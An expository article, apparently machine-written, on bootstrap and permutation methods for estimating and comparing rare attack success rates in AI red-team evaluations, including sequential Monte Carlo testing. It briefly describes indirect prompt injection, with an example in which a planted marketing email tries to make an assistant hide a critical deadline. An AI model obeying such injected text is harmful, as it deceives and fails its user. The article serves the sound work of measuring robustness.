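# Bootstrap and Permutation Inference for Rare Failures in Adversarial Testing of AI Systems

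## Rare failures and the two ways of resampling them

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the practice of attacking an AI system to find out how often it misbehaves. Testers count the attacks that work. When the system resists nearly all of them, the count is small, perhaps two in 500. It is then hard to know how far to trust the failure rate, or whether it differs from another system's rate that is based on nine failures. Many evaluators use resampling, in which a computer builds thousands of artificial data sets from the observed one and records how much the result varies among them. The two standard forms are the bootstrap, which gives an interval around an estimate, and the permutation test, which gives a p-value for a comparison. With few failures, both raise the questions of how many artificial data sets are needed before the answer stops depending on the computer's random seed,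 and how good the answer is even with an unlimited number of them.

### What an evaluation records

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a typical test. An attack rewrites a harmful request, for instance by adding a suffix or encoding the text. The target system responds, and a judge (a person, a text-matching rule or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. One run of one attack against one system is an attempt. A failure is an attempt in which the attack succeeds, so the word always refers to the system. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as an estimate of an underlying probability, the rate testers would find if they could repeat the same kind of attack forever. Their main worry is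 that two ASRs often measure different things, for example because the attack sets differ, and resampling cannot fix that.

Testers usually make many attempts on each scenario, which consists of a task and a target behaviour. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent reads while it works. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker, who controls the text of a marketing message, tries to make the assistant mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Most scenarios used two judges, one to check whether the agent had taken the harmful action and another to score whether its final reply concealed this. The 464 participants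 made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, failed in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60, and had no failures on 24 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Better defences shrink these counts further. Anthropic's page on its prompt-injection defences reports that Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 8.0% on its own and 1.4% with improved safeguards, against an attacker that adapts to the system. Each figure is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the lower rate means about 30 to 45 failures. In July 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that prompt-injection robustness had improved more than anything else in its agentic safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that single attempts on one benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time, down from 0.5% for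 Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios.

The precision of an estimated rare failure rate depends mostly on the number of failures, so adding attempts helps less than one might hope. The standard error, as a fraction of the rate, is about one divided by the square root of the failure count, which gives 71% for two failures, 33% for nine, and 13% for sixty.

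### Two failures against nine

All the calculations that follow use one invented example. System A fails 2 times in 500 attempts and system B fails 9 times in 500, so their failure rates are 0.4% and 1.8%, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. All 1,000 attempts are independent, meaning that once the system is known, the outcome of one attempt does not help predict the outcome of another.

Real attempts are rarely independent. They come in clusters that share a scenario, an attack or an attacker, and outcomes within a cluster tend to agree. The Opus figures show signs of this. If each of 15 attempts had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once in about 3.0% of cases, but Schneier on Security reports 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts. For Opus 4.8 the figure is 5.5%, compared with 7.2% under independence. Rounding is too small to explain either gap.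 A mixture of a few breakable scenarios and many nearly unbreakable ones would produce this pattern.

Evaluators usually want to use the two counts to calculate a confidence interval for the difference, a p-value, or both. A 95% confidence interval comes from a rule designed so that, if the whole evaluation were repeated many times, 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. The percentage that actually contain it is the rule's coverage, which can be well below 95%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage describes intervals over many repetitions and cannot be read as the probability that a particular interval contains the true difference.

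The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two systems are equally robust, an assumption called the null hypothesis. Evaluators who want a verdict declare a difference when the p-value is at or below a cut-off they fixed in advance, usually 0.05. Greenland and colleagues point out that the probability also assumes everything else in the statistical model, including independence, so in red teaming a small p-value may reflect clustering rather than a difference in robustness. A large p-value doesn't show that the systems are equally robust either, because eleven failures are too few to rule out many sizeable differences.

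A test's size is the probability, over many evaluations, of a significant result when there is no true difference. Its power is the probability of a significant result when there is a true difference of a stated magnitude.

The textbook interval, based on the normal approximation, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the observed failure rate and N is the number of attempts. For system A this gives 0.40% ± 0.55%, so the lower limit is −0.15%, an impossible failure rate. With 500 attempts, the lower limit is negative whenever there are one, two or three failures. With zero failures, the term under the root is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly suggests certainty, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position*. The corresponding formula for the difference between systems A and B gives an interval of 0.11 to 2.69 percentage points. This excludes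 zero, but one more failure by system A would change the interval to −0.15 to 2.55, which includes zero.

These defects are one reason why evaluators turn to resampling, and their software makes it easy. *Scoring Metrics*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, lists a bootstrap standard error that uses 1,000 resamples by default and an optional bootstrap interval. But for yes/no scores, the same page recommends the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that needs no random numbers and whose limits always stay between 0 and 1.

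### One bootstrap resample

The bootstrap simulates repeating an evaluation. Nobody can draw fresh attempts from the unlimited supply of possible ones, so the computer draws from the observed attempts instead. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes the procedure for two samples, which works as follows on the example.

System A's results can be pictured as 500 slips of paper, two of them marked "failure". The computer draws a slip, records the result, puts the slip back, and repeats this until it has recorded 500 results. Because each slip goes back, some are drawn several times and others never; any given slip is missing from about 37% of such samples of 500. If one failure slip is drawn twice and the other once, the artificial sample for system A has three failures, a rate of 0.6%. The computer does the same with system B's own 500 slips and gets,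 say, seven failures, or 1.4%. This pair of artificial samples is one resample, and its result is the difference between the two rates, 0.8 percentage points.

The computer then starts again from the original slips. The number of resamples is written *B*, in italics to distinguish it from system B. With *B* = 10,000, the percentile interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the 10,000 differences to the 97.5% quantile, or from about the 250th smallest difference to about the 250th largest.

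Hesterberg warns that resampling helps measure the uncertainty of an estimate but does not improve the estimate itself, because the resampled differences cluster around the observed 1.4 points wherever the true difference lies. For a single rate, the bootstrap standard error (the standard deviation of the resampled results) approaches √(p(1 − p)/N) as *B* grows, which is the same value the normal approximation uses. Evaluators who put it into the usual plus-or-minus formula therefore get an interval with the same defects as the normal approximation.

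### One permutation

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the systems are equally robust, the labels "system A" and "system B" carry no information about the outcomes, and any other assignment of labels was just as likely. So the computer shuffles all 1,000 slips, including the eleven failures, in one pile and deals 500 to system A and the remaining 500 to system B. No slip goes back into the pile. Suppose system A gets five failures and system B gets six. The difference is 0.2 points, less than the observed 1.4, so this shuffle is not counted as matching or exceeding the observed gap. A split of two and nine or one and ten would be counted.

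After *B* shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the observed one. Hesterberg's recipe adds one to both the number of such shuffles and the total, and doubles the result for a two-sided test. The shuffled differences centre on zero because the procedure assumes no difference. The permutation test therefore suits p-values, while the bootstrap, which doesn't make this assumption, suits confidence intervals.

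Every shuffle contains exactly eleven failures. In a pooled bootstrap, an evaluator would instead draw both artificial samples with replacement from the combined data, so the total number of failures would vary, mostly between 5 and 18. Hesterberg prefers the permutation test for this reason. In his example, the rare items are three outliers. The permutation test shows how unusual the observed difference is given that there are three outliers, whereas the pooled bootstrap also includes data sets with more or fewer.

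Ronald Fisher first described the idea in 1935 and assumed that the statistician would go through every possible relabelling, of which the example has about 10²⁹⁹. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) trace the now common practice of using a random subset to a 1957 paper by Meyer Dwass. They also state that the test assumes the observations are independent and follow one common distribution under the null hypothesis. Clustered attempts violate the independence assumption.

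When testers run the same 500 attacks against both systems, the results come in pairs, so a different shuffle is appropriate. For each pair, the sign-flip test swaps the two systems' results with probability 1/2. The swap changes nothing if both systems resist the attack or both fail, so only the discordant pairs, in which one system fails and the other does not, affect the p-value.

### Two sources of error

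Hesterberg separates two sources of chance in any resampling result. The testers ran only a sample of the attempts they might have run, and the computer draws only a sample of the resamples it might draw.

The first kind is usually called sampling error, and it is large when failures are rare. Suppose that system A's true failure rate is 0.4%. A new evaluation of 500 attempts would produce no failures about 13% of the time and five or more about 5% of the time. Only more attempts, or more informative ones, reduce this uncertainty.

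The second kind is Monte Carlo error, the gap between the reported interval or p-value and the ideal one that unlimited resamples would give. It shrinks as *B* grows, so more computing time can make it negligible. Until then, two people who analyse the same 2 and 9 failures with different seeds can report different numbers and, near the cut-off, different verdicts. The resampling risk is the probability that a finite *B* gives a different verdict from the ideal p-value. Publishing the seed lets others reproduce a result but doesn't bring it closer to the ideal one.

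Drawing more resamples does not reduce sampling error. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) compares attack success rates on six models with a fresh and with an accumulated history, and computes intervals for the differences from *B* = 2,000 resamples. Claude Sonnet 5 had no failures in either condition, so every resampled difference would be zero however many resamples were drawn. The paper reports the observed zero as a negative control and gives no interval for this model.

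*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that a bootstrap of all-zero data does not establish zero risk, and gives the exact binomial upper limit for independent trials, 1 − 0.025^(1/N). If system A had resisted all 500 attempts, this limit would be 0.74%, while the bootstrap interval would run from 0 to 0 at any *B*. The bootstrap interval would have no Monte Carlo error but would still be useless.

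### What the evidence can show

Mathematics gives the firmest answers about Monte Carlo error. Phipson and Smyth, for instance, derive how often a test raises a false alarm for any number of random draws, so nobody has to estimate this by simulation. Their proof assumes that all observations differ from one another, however, whereas attempts have just two outcomes. Exact calculation can handle such data. Eleven failures can be split between two systems in only twelve ways, from none and eleven to eleven and none, and a formula gives the probability of each, so the ideal p-value for the example needs no resampling. The ideal bootstrap result can be calculated too, since, as Hesterberg notes, yes/no data allow comparatively few distinct resamples. Each calculation holds only for the rates and numbers of attempts that went into it.

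Simulation is useful where formulas become unwieldy, as they do with clusters. The investigator chooses a true rate, generates many artificial evaluations from it, computes an interval for each and counts how many intervals contain the true rate. In their basic design, Bowyer and colleagues generated 80,000 data sets of 3 to 100 items. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that percentile intervals often miss their nominal coverage in small samples with high success rates. How well such results apply to red teaming depends on the true rates the investigator chose. In their first experiment, Bowyer and colleagues spread the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in a hundred was below 1%, where the most robust systems now lie.

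Published evaluations show which counts occur in practice, how attempts cluster, and which methods and values of *B* evaluators choose. They cannot show whether a given interval contained the true failure rate, because nobody knows that rate for a real system.

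## Mathematical results on how many resamples a p-value needs

In the example with 2 and 9 failures, exact calculation gives an ideal two-sided p-value of about 0.064. An evaluator who estimates it by shuffling the labels 999 times will usually get something close to that, but an unlucky random seed can give 0.05 or less. The error in the estimate is fairly simple to analyze because each shuffle either is or isn't a hit, meaning a shuffle whose difference is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The number of hits among *B* shuffles is *b*. Sign-flip tests and bootstrap tests also count hits, so the same results apply to them.

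### Adding one to the count

The obvious estimate of the p-value, *b*/*B*, is unbiased, but a test that uses it usually raises false alarms too often. Phipson and Smyth show this by assuming that the two systems are equally robust and that no two shuffles give exactly the same difference. The ideal p-value is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across evaluations. For a given ideal p-value *p*, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution with *B* trials and probability *p*. Averaging over *p* gives every count from 0 to *B* the same probability, 1/(*B* + 1).

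A ranking argument gives the same result. If the systems are equally robust, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so the real difference is equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places when ranked with the *B* shuffled differences. Zero hits means first place, one hit means second place, and so on.

The probability of *b* hits or fewer is therefore (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). Few hits are the extreme result here, so this fraction is itself a p-value at any *B*. The added one is part of the exact probability, not a safety margin. Phipson and Smyth trace exact expressions of this kind to Dwass's 1957 paper on random permutations and to a 1963 comment by George Barnard, who seems to have been the first to suggest Monte Carlo tests. They say statisticians largely forgot the results on random permutations, and many textbooks came to treat the p-value as an unknown quantity to estimate.

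The same argument gives the size of a test based on *b*/*B*. If the evaluator declares a difference whenever *b*/*B* is at most a cut-off α, the size is (⌊*B*α⌋ + 1)/(*B* + 1), where the brackets mean rounding down. With *B* = 1,000, a cut-off of 0.05 gives a size of 51/1,001, or 5.1%, which hardly matters, but a cut-off of 0.001 gives 2/1,001, almost twice the nominal level. The size can never fall below 1/(*B* + 1), because zero hits give a p-value of zero, which passes every cut-off. Phipson and Smyth work through a genetics study with 30,000 tests and 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 of the p-values would be exactly zero and would remain significant after any correction for the number of tests.

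The assumption that no two differences are equal fails badly for attack results. In the example, about one shuffle in twenty exactly reproduces the observed 1.4-point gap. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, point out that counting every tie as a hit keeps the p-value valid but conservative, meaning the false-alarm rate is at most α and may be lower. Defining a hit as "at least as large" already counts ties as hits.

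Random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the real labelling, which makes the exact p-value slightly smaller than (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). For example, two groups of five observations allow 252 labellings. If none of 100 shuffles produces a result at least as extreme as the observed one, Phipson and Smyth's exact formula gives 0.0080 and the simple one gives 0.0099. Two groups of 500 allow so many labellings that repeats are not a concern.

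### How far a reported p-value strays

For a fixed data set, the standard error of the reported p-value is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*B*), where *p* is the ideal p-value and *B* is the number of shuffles. Halving the error takes four times as many shuffles. Smaller p-values need more shuffles for the same relative precision. For a standard error equal to 10% of the p-value, *B* must be (1 − *p*)/(0.01*p*), which is 1,900 at *p* = 0.05 and 99,900 at *p* = 0.001. Both amount to roughly 100 hits, so the precision of a p-value depends on the number of hits just as the precision of a failure rate depends on the number of failures.

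These figures describe a typical error, and keeping the error below a set limit with high probability takes more resamples. Davidson and MacKinnon's *Bootstrap Tests* gives a formula from Andrews and Buchinsky for the number needed, given the limit on relative error and the desired probability. Keeping the relative error below 10% with 95% probability takes about 7,300 resamples at *p* = 0.05 and about 384,000 at *p* = 0.001.

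In the example *p* is 0.064, and the binomial distribution gives the share of seeds that would lead an evaluator to report a significant difference at the 0.05 level:

| *B* | Standard error of the reported p-value | Share of seeds giving 0.05 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.025 | 23% |
| 999 | 0.008 | 3% |
| 1,999 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| 9,999 | 0.002 | under one in 100 million |

At *B* = 9,999, about 95% of seeds give a p-value between 0.059 and 0.069, which is precise enough for practical purposes. The table assumes the evaluator counts large differences in both directions. Hesterberg's recipe counts one direction and doubles the result. The ideal p-value is the same, but the estimate is based on half as many resamples with large differences. At *B* = 999, this raises the share of seeds that give a p-value at or below 0.05 from about 3% to about 9%.

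A 3% chance of the wrong verdict is compatible with a false-alarm rate that stays below 5% at any *B*. *Inference with Sequential Monte-Carlo Computation of p-values* (Stoepker and Castro, 2024) explains that the 5% is an average over all the data sets that equally robust systems might produce. Most of those data sets have an ideal p-value far from 0.05. In some it is just above 0.05, and the shuffles can wrongly give significance, while in others it is just below, and they can wrongly withhold it. An evaluator has only one data set, so the averaging doesn't help. Stoepker and Castro calculate that with an ideal p-value of 0.06 and 1,000 resamples, 7.8% of runs mistakenly reject the null hypothesis purely because of the random numbers.

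This probability is called the resampling risk. Gandy (2018), in *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk*, quotes a risk of 14.6% for 999 resamples, a cut-off of 0.1 and an ideal p-value of 0.11. He also notes that for any fixed *B*, however large, the worst-case risk is at least 50%.

The reason is that no procedure with a fixed number of shuffles can reliably distinguish an evaluation whose ideal p-value is just below the cut-off from one whose ideal p-value is just above it. The procedure therefore gives a significant result with nearly the same probability in both. If that probability is 40%, the verdict is wrong 60% of the time in the first evaluation, and if it is 60%, the verdict is wrong 60% of the time in the second. These errors matter little, though, because p-values of 0.0499 and 0.0501 should not lead to different conclusions. Resampling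 risk is a practical problem mainly when *B* is so small that even ideal p-values like 0.064 have a substantial chance of being estimated on the wrong side of the cut-off.

### The smallest p-value that *B* allows

Since *b* is at least zero, the p-value (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1) is at least 1/(*B* + 1). With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. This is small enough for a single comparison at the 0.05 level, but evaluators often compare many systems at once.

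The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe covered 13 models, which make 78 pairs. If all the models were equally robust and an evaluator tested every pair at 0.05, about four pairs would be significant by chance, on average. The Bonferroni correction keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5% by dividing the cut-off by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.05/78, or 0.00064. The smallest p-value that *B* resamples can produce is 1/(*B* + 1), so *B* must be at least 1,559 to reach that cut-off. At *B* = 1,000, no pair can be significant, even if one model failed on every attempt and the other on none.

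With the minimum *B* of 1,559, a pair can reach significance only if it has zero hits in all 1,559 shuffles. A pair whose ideal p-value is half the cut-off would do so only 61% of the time. Estimating a p-value at the cut-off with a relative standard error of 10% takes a *B* of about 156,000. For plain failure counts, a computer can run that many shuffles for all 78 pairs quickly, so there is no good reason to use a *B* near the minimum.

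The uncorrected estimate *b*/*B* is most harmful when it falls below the floor to zero. Phipson and Smyth stress that under a correction for many tests, the relative error of a small p-value matters, and reporting a small positive p-value as zero is a relative error of 100%. With *B* = 1,000 and equally robust systems, each pair has about a one in 1,000 chance of zero hits, and so of a p-value of zero, if ties are rare. That chance is above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00064, so the correction's guarantee on false positives no longer holds.

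More shuffles cannot help if the data contain too few failures. If two systems have 500 attempts each and eleven failures in total, the most lopsided split (0 against 11) has an ideal p-value of about 0.0009, so no *B* will bring the pair's p-value below 0.00064.

### What a small *B* costs in power

Random error in the p-value can also hide a real difference. Davidson and MacKinnon measured this loss of power with a simple test of whether the mean of four normally distributed observations is zero. The ideal p-value for this test is known, so they could compare it with the simulated one across a million artificial data sets. The loss was largest with a strong effect, a strict cut-off and few resamples. At a cut-off of 0.01, the ideal test detected the effect 62% of the time, and the test with *B* = 99 only 50% of the time. Under these conditions, a single hit makes the result non-significant,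 and even when the ideal p-value is 0.005, about 39% of runs have at least one hit.

They conclude that keeping the loss to about one percentage point takes at least 399 resamples at a cut-off of 0.05 and 1,499 at 0.01. In their simulations, the loss shrank in proportion to 1/(*B* + 1). The general upper bound, which goes back to work by Jöckel, shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1/(*B* + 1), so other tests could need far more resamples.

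Davidson and MacKinnon's test statistic can take any value, but a comparison of eleven failures has only a few possible p-values, so limiting *B* affects it differently. In the example, the next more extreme split, 1 and 10, has an ideal p-value of about 0.011. With *B* = 399 shuffles, its estimated p-value would almost always fall below 0.05. The split of 2 and 9 has an ideal p-value of 0.064, but its estimate would wrongly fall below 0.05 for about one seed in ten. Using 399 shuffles therefore loses almost no power here, but the result still depends too much on the seed. Their minimum values of *B* address only the loss of power.

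They also recommend choosing *B* so that α(*B* + 1) is a whole number. The possible p-values are multiples of 1/(*B* + 1), and the test is stricter than intended if the cut-off isn't one of them. With *B* = 30 and α = 0.05, for example, a result is significant only with zero hits, so the size is 1/31, or 3.2%. The smallest suitable values of *B* are 19 for a cut-off of 0.05 and 99 for 0.01, and the rule is why statisticians like numbers such as 999 and 9,999. For the 78 pairs, *B* + 1 should be a multiple of 1,560. At *B* = 15,599, a pair is significant with nine hits or fewer. Once *B* is in the thousands, the rule makes little difference at ordinary cut-offs. At *B* = 1,000 and α = 0.05, ignoring it lowers the size from 5% to 4.995%.

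### Letting the hits decide when to stop

A fixed *B* wastes computation on clear cases and may be too small for close ones. If the first 200 shuffles contain 80 hits, the p-value is clearly above 0.05 without running another 9,800. Sequential methods track the number of hits during resampling and stop when the verdict is clear. An evaluator who compares two plain counts doesn't need them, because a formula gives the ideal p-value. They are useful when clusters rule out the formula and each resample takes substantial computing time, for instance because it requires refitting a statistical model.

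The oldest such method in Stoepker and Castro's survey is Julian Besag and Peter Clifford's, from 1991. The evaluator fixes a number of hits *h* and a maximum number of shuffles *M*, and the computer shuffles until it reaches either one. If the *h*-th hit comes at shuffle number *l*, before the maximum, the p-value is *h*/*l*. Otherwise it is (*b* + 1)/(*M* + 1), as with a fixed number of shuffles. Hits come quickly when the p-value is large, so the run is shorter when the systems look more alike, and it never stops early in favour of a significant result.

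The Besag-Clifford p-value is valid on average over data sets, but the method does not bound the resampling risk. In the example with *h* = 10, the tenth hit comes after about 156 shuffles on average. The reported p-value is 0.05 or less if the tenth hit comes at shuffle 200 or later, which happens for about 18% of seeds. With *h* = 50 and *M* = 999, the verdict is always the same as with a fixed *B* of 999, because in both cases the result is significant when there are fewer than 50 hits in 999 shuffles. The resampling risk is therefore still about 3%, but the typical run ends after about 780 shuffles instead of 999.

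Davidson and MacKinnon's pretest procedure is designed to give stable results. It starts with 99 resamples and calculates the p-value. If this is below α, it tests the hypothesis that the ideal p-value is α or more, using the binomial distribution and a strict significance level such as 0.001. If the p-value is above α, it tests the opposite hypothesis. Sampling stops if the hypothesis is rejected. Otherwise, the procedure roughly doubles the number of resamples, to 199, then 399, and so on up to a maximum of 12,799. Sampling ends after one or two rounds in easy cases and reaches the maximum only when the ideal p-value is very close to α.

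In simulations with two million data sets per setting, the procedure was more accurate than a fixed *B* of similar size. When the null hypothesis was true, it used 421 resamples on average and its verdict differed from the ideal one in 0.15% of data sets, against 0.83% for a fixed *B* of 439. When the ideal test had a power of 75%, more p-values lay near the cut-off. The procedure then used 1,974 resamples on average and its verdict differed in 0.85% of data sets, against 2.12% for a fixed *B* of 1,999. Andrews and Buchinsky's method, which is designed to reach a set relative error for every p-value, needed about 10,300 resamples in this setting to reach 1.07%, because it also uses resamples on p-values far from the cut-off.

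Gandy objects that the pretest is meant to bound the resampling risk but does not guarantee that bound. The procedure may test up to eight times, each test could lead it to stop with the wrong conclusion, and it does not correct for this repetition. The objection is correct, although in the simulations the harm appears small in ordinary cases. An evaluator who wants a guarantee needs one of the two methods below.

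### Bounding the resampling risk

In Gandy's method, the evaluator chooses the largest acceptable resampling risk, ε, say 0.001. The computer then works out an upper and a lower limit on the number of hits for every number of shuffles *n*. It stops shuffling as soon as the number of hits reaches either limit. The evaluator concludes that the p-value is above α if the hits reached the upper limit, and below α if they reached the lower one.

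The computer calculates the limits for an ideal p-value of exactly α, which is the hardest case. At each step *n*, it makes the limits as narrow as possible while keeping the probability of having reached the upper limit so far at or below ε*n*/(1,000 + *n*), and does the same for the lower limit. This bound starts near zero, is half of ε after 1,000 shuffles and approaches ε as the run continues. Because the bound covers all steps together, the computer can check the limits after every shuffle without exceeding it. Gandy proves that the resampling risk is at most ε whatever the ideal p-value, and that the expected number of shuffles is finite unless the ideal p-value equals α.

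The price is that nobody knows in advance how long a run will take. Gandy gives an approximate lower limit on the average length for any method with such a guarantee, based on Abraham Wald's work on sequential tests in the 1940s. For small ε it is close to

log(1/ε) / [*p* log(*p*/α) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − α))].

The denominator measures how easily one can distinguish *p* from α using a series of hits and misses, and it goes to zero as *p* approaches α. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, a run needs, on average, at least about 50 shuffles if the ideal p-value is 0.2, about 3,600 if it is 0.064 as in the example, and about 660,000 if it is 0.051. If it is exactly 0.05, the run will almost certainly never end.

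Gandy applied his method to a table of 39 observations with many small counts. A plain bootstrap test with 1,000 resamples gave a p-value of 0.041, which looks significant. After the same number of resamples, his method had not stopped, and it showed only that the final estimate would be between 0.027 and 0.080. It stopped after 8,574 resamples with a p-value of 0.040, so the plain test's answer was right, although 1,000 resamples were too few to establish that.

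*A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (Ding, Gandy and Hahn, 2016) gives the same guarantee with a simpler procedure, based on a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals for the ideal p-value, one after each shuffle, built so that with probability at least 1 − ε all of them contain it. The computer stops when α is outside the current interval, which it can check without calculating the interval. After *n* shuffles with *b* hits, it finds the binomial probability of exactly *b* hits in *n* trials when the ideal p-value is α, multiplies it by *n* + 1, and stops if the product is ε or less.

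With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, a run without any hits stops after 242 shuffles, since 243 × 0.95²⁴² is just under 0.001. In the example, if hits come at exactly the expected rate of 6.4%, the run stops after about 6,200 shuffles and the difference is declared not significant. The method is more conservative than necessary. Ding and colleagues calculated that over 50,000 steps, the probability of wrongly reaching the upper limit is about half the permitted 0.001, and the probability of wrongly reaching the lower limit is less than a twentieth of it. On a comparison of penguin counts, the method needed 1,440 resamples on average, against 1,131 for Gandy's method. But an evaluator can program it in a few lines and has to set only α and ε.

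Both guarantees no longer hold if the evaluator sets a maximum number of shuffles. Ding and colleagues gave several methods a maximum of about 13,000, and the resampling risk of every method reached at least 50% when the ideal p-value equalled α. With the confidence sequence method, the risk was high only in a narrow band around α. An evaluator who has to stop at the maximum can report that the p-value is too close to α to call, which is more informative than forcing a decision.

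Both methods can raise the ordinary false-alarm rate slightly above α. Stoepker and Castro prove that if the resampling risk is at most ε, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε, or 5.1% with the values above. Using α − ε as the cut-off for the ideal p-value keeps the rate at or below α.

### Testing by betting

Fischer and Ramdas start from the false-alarm rate instead. They imagine a gambler who begins with one dollar and bets before each shuffle on whether it will be a hit. The odds are fair if the systems are equally robust. In that case, by the ranking argument, the probability that shuffle *t* is a hit after *b* hits in the first *t* − 1 shuffles is (*b* + 1)/(*t* + 1). This probability is one half for the first shuffle and falls with each shuffle that is not a hit. A gambler who believes the systems differ expects few hits and bets against hits.

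Jean Ville proved that a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1/20 chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. The evaluator can therefore declare a difference at the 0.05 level as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars. The false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% even if the evaluator looks after every shuffle, stops for any reason or resumes later. Fischer and Ramdas call this property anytime validity. The Besag-Clifford p-value lacks it because it is valid only when the run ends by the Besag-Clifford stopping rule.

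How quickly the money grows depends on the betting strategy. The most aggressive strategy bets everything against a hit on each shuffle. The gambler has two dollars after one shuffle without a hit, three after two, and 20 after 19, but loses everything at the first hit. In the example, 19 shuffles pass without a hit for about 28% of seeds, and for those seeds the strategy wrongly produces a significant result. Anytime validity keeps the strategy's false-alarm rate over all data sets to at most 5%, but it does not guarantee a low resampling risk on a particular data set.

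Fischer and Ramdas prefer to average over many gamblers, each of whom assumes a constant hit rate somewhere between 0 and a value *c* slightly below α. After *T* shuffles with *b* hits, the average wealth is (1 − *F*)/*c*, where *F* is the probability of *b* or fewer hits in *T* + 1 binomial trials with probability *c*. If the ideal p-value is below *c*, the wealth approaches 1/*c*, which is more than 20, so the run is certain to end in a significant result. The resampling risk for such p-values is therefore zero, which no fixed *B* can achieve, but only if the evaluator is willing to keep shuffling. Fischer and Ramdas also suggest stopping when the wealth drops below α, which saves many shuffles when there is no difference but weakens the guarantee.

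A *c* closer to α covers more p-values but makes the runs longer. With *c* = 0.04, 39 shuffles without a hit are enough for significance, while *c* = 0.049 requires 77. Runs are longest when the ideal p-value is close to *c*.

Fischer and Ramdas tested the method on a medical trial with yes/no outcomes. The trial had 18 successes among 32 treated patients and 5 among 21 controls, for which an exact test gives a p-value of 0.026. In 1,000 runs, averaging over gamblers with *c* = 0.0475 always gave a significant result, after 147 shuffles on average. A simpler strategy with one assumed hit rate needed 85. The Besag-Clifford method with *h* = 10 used 200 and did not reach significance in 3 of the 1,000 runs. In simulations with at most 1,000 shuffles, the method's power was close to that of the Besag-Clifford method at a cut-off of 0.05 but noticeably lower at 0.01.

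The guarantee limits the resampling risk only when the ideal p-value is at or below α, the case that mainly concerns Fischer and Ramdas. They regard extra significant results above α as a gain in power, since the overall false-alarm rate is controlled anyway. An evaluator whose ideal p-value is 0.064 may instead regard a significant result as an error. With *c* = 0.04, 7.6% of seeds give significance because their first 39 shuffles contain no hit, and other sequences can also give it. This 7.6% alone is more than twice the risk at a fixed *B* of 999. For a published claim that one AI system is more robust than another, Gandy's method or the confidence sequence method is the better choice, because both also limit the risk of a significant result when the ideal p-value is above α.

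All these sequential methods except Besag and Clifford's are designed mainly to give a verdict, and the p-value they report when they stop can mislead. Stoepker and Castro ran Gandy's method and the betting method 1,000 times each on a case with an ideal p-value of 0.04. Gandy's method often stopped with an estimate well below 0.04, which would wrongly suggest that the result could have passed a much stricter cut-off. The p-value from averaging over gamblers approaches α or 1 as the run continues, so it adds no information to the verdict.

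Stoepker and Castro propose a method for evaluators who want the p-value itself. After every shuffle, it calculates an upper confidence limit for the ideal p-value from a confidence sequence with error probability ε. The reported p-value is the lowest limit so far plus ε. It is valid on average over data sets and falls below the ideal p-value with probability at most ε. As shuffling continues, it can only go down, and it approaches the ideal p-value plus ε. The evaluator can stop at any time.

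## Mathematical results on how many resamples an interval needs

An estimated p-value is a share of resamples. The lower endpoint of a 95% interval is the difference that has 2.5% of the resamples below it. Random error in the resampled shares therefore causes random error in the endpoint, which is larger where resamples are sparse, as in the tails.

### Standard errors and interval ends

The bootstrap standard error uses every resample. If the resampled results are normally distributed, its relative Monte Carlo error with *B* resamples is about 1/√(2*B*), which is 5% for 200 resamples and 2.2% for 1,000.

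The error of an interval end takes one more step to derive. Let *q* be the ideal quantile at level α, so that a share α of unlimited resamples would lie below it. Among *B* resamples, the share below *q* has a standard error of √(α(1 − α)/*B*). Moving the end a short distance changes the share by that distance times *f*(*q*), the density of the resampled results at *q*. Dividing by *f*(*q*) therefore converts an error in the share into an error in the end, and the variance of the estimated quantile is approximately

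α(1 − α) / (*B* *f*(*q*)²).

For a normal curve with standard deviation *s* and α = 2.5%, this gives the endpoint a Monte Carlo standard error of 2.67*s*/√*B*. Reducing this to 5% of *s* takes about 2,850 resamples, whereas estimating the bootstrap standard error to the same precision takes 200. If evaluators instead multiply the bootstrap standard error by 1.96 and report a plus-or-minus interval, each endpoint has a Monte Carlo standard error of 1.39*s*/√*B*. They then need a little over a quarter as many resamples as a percentile interval of the same precision.

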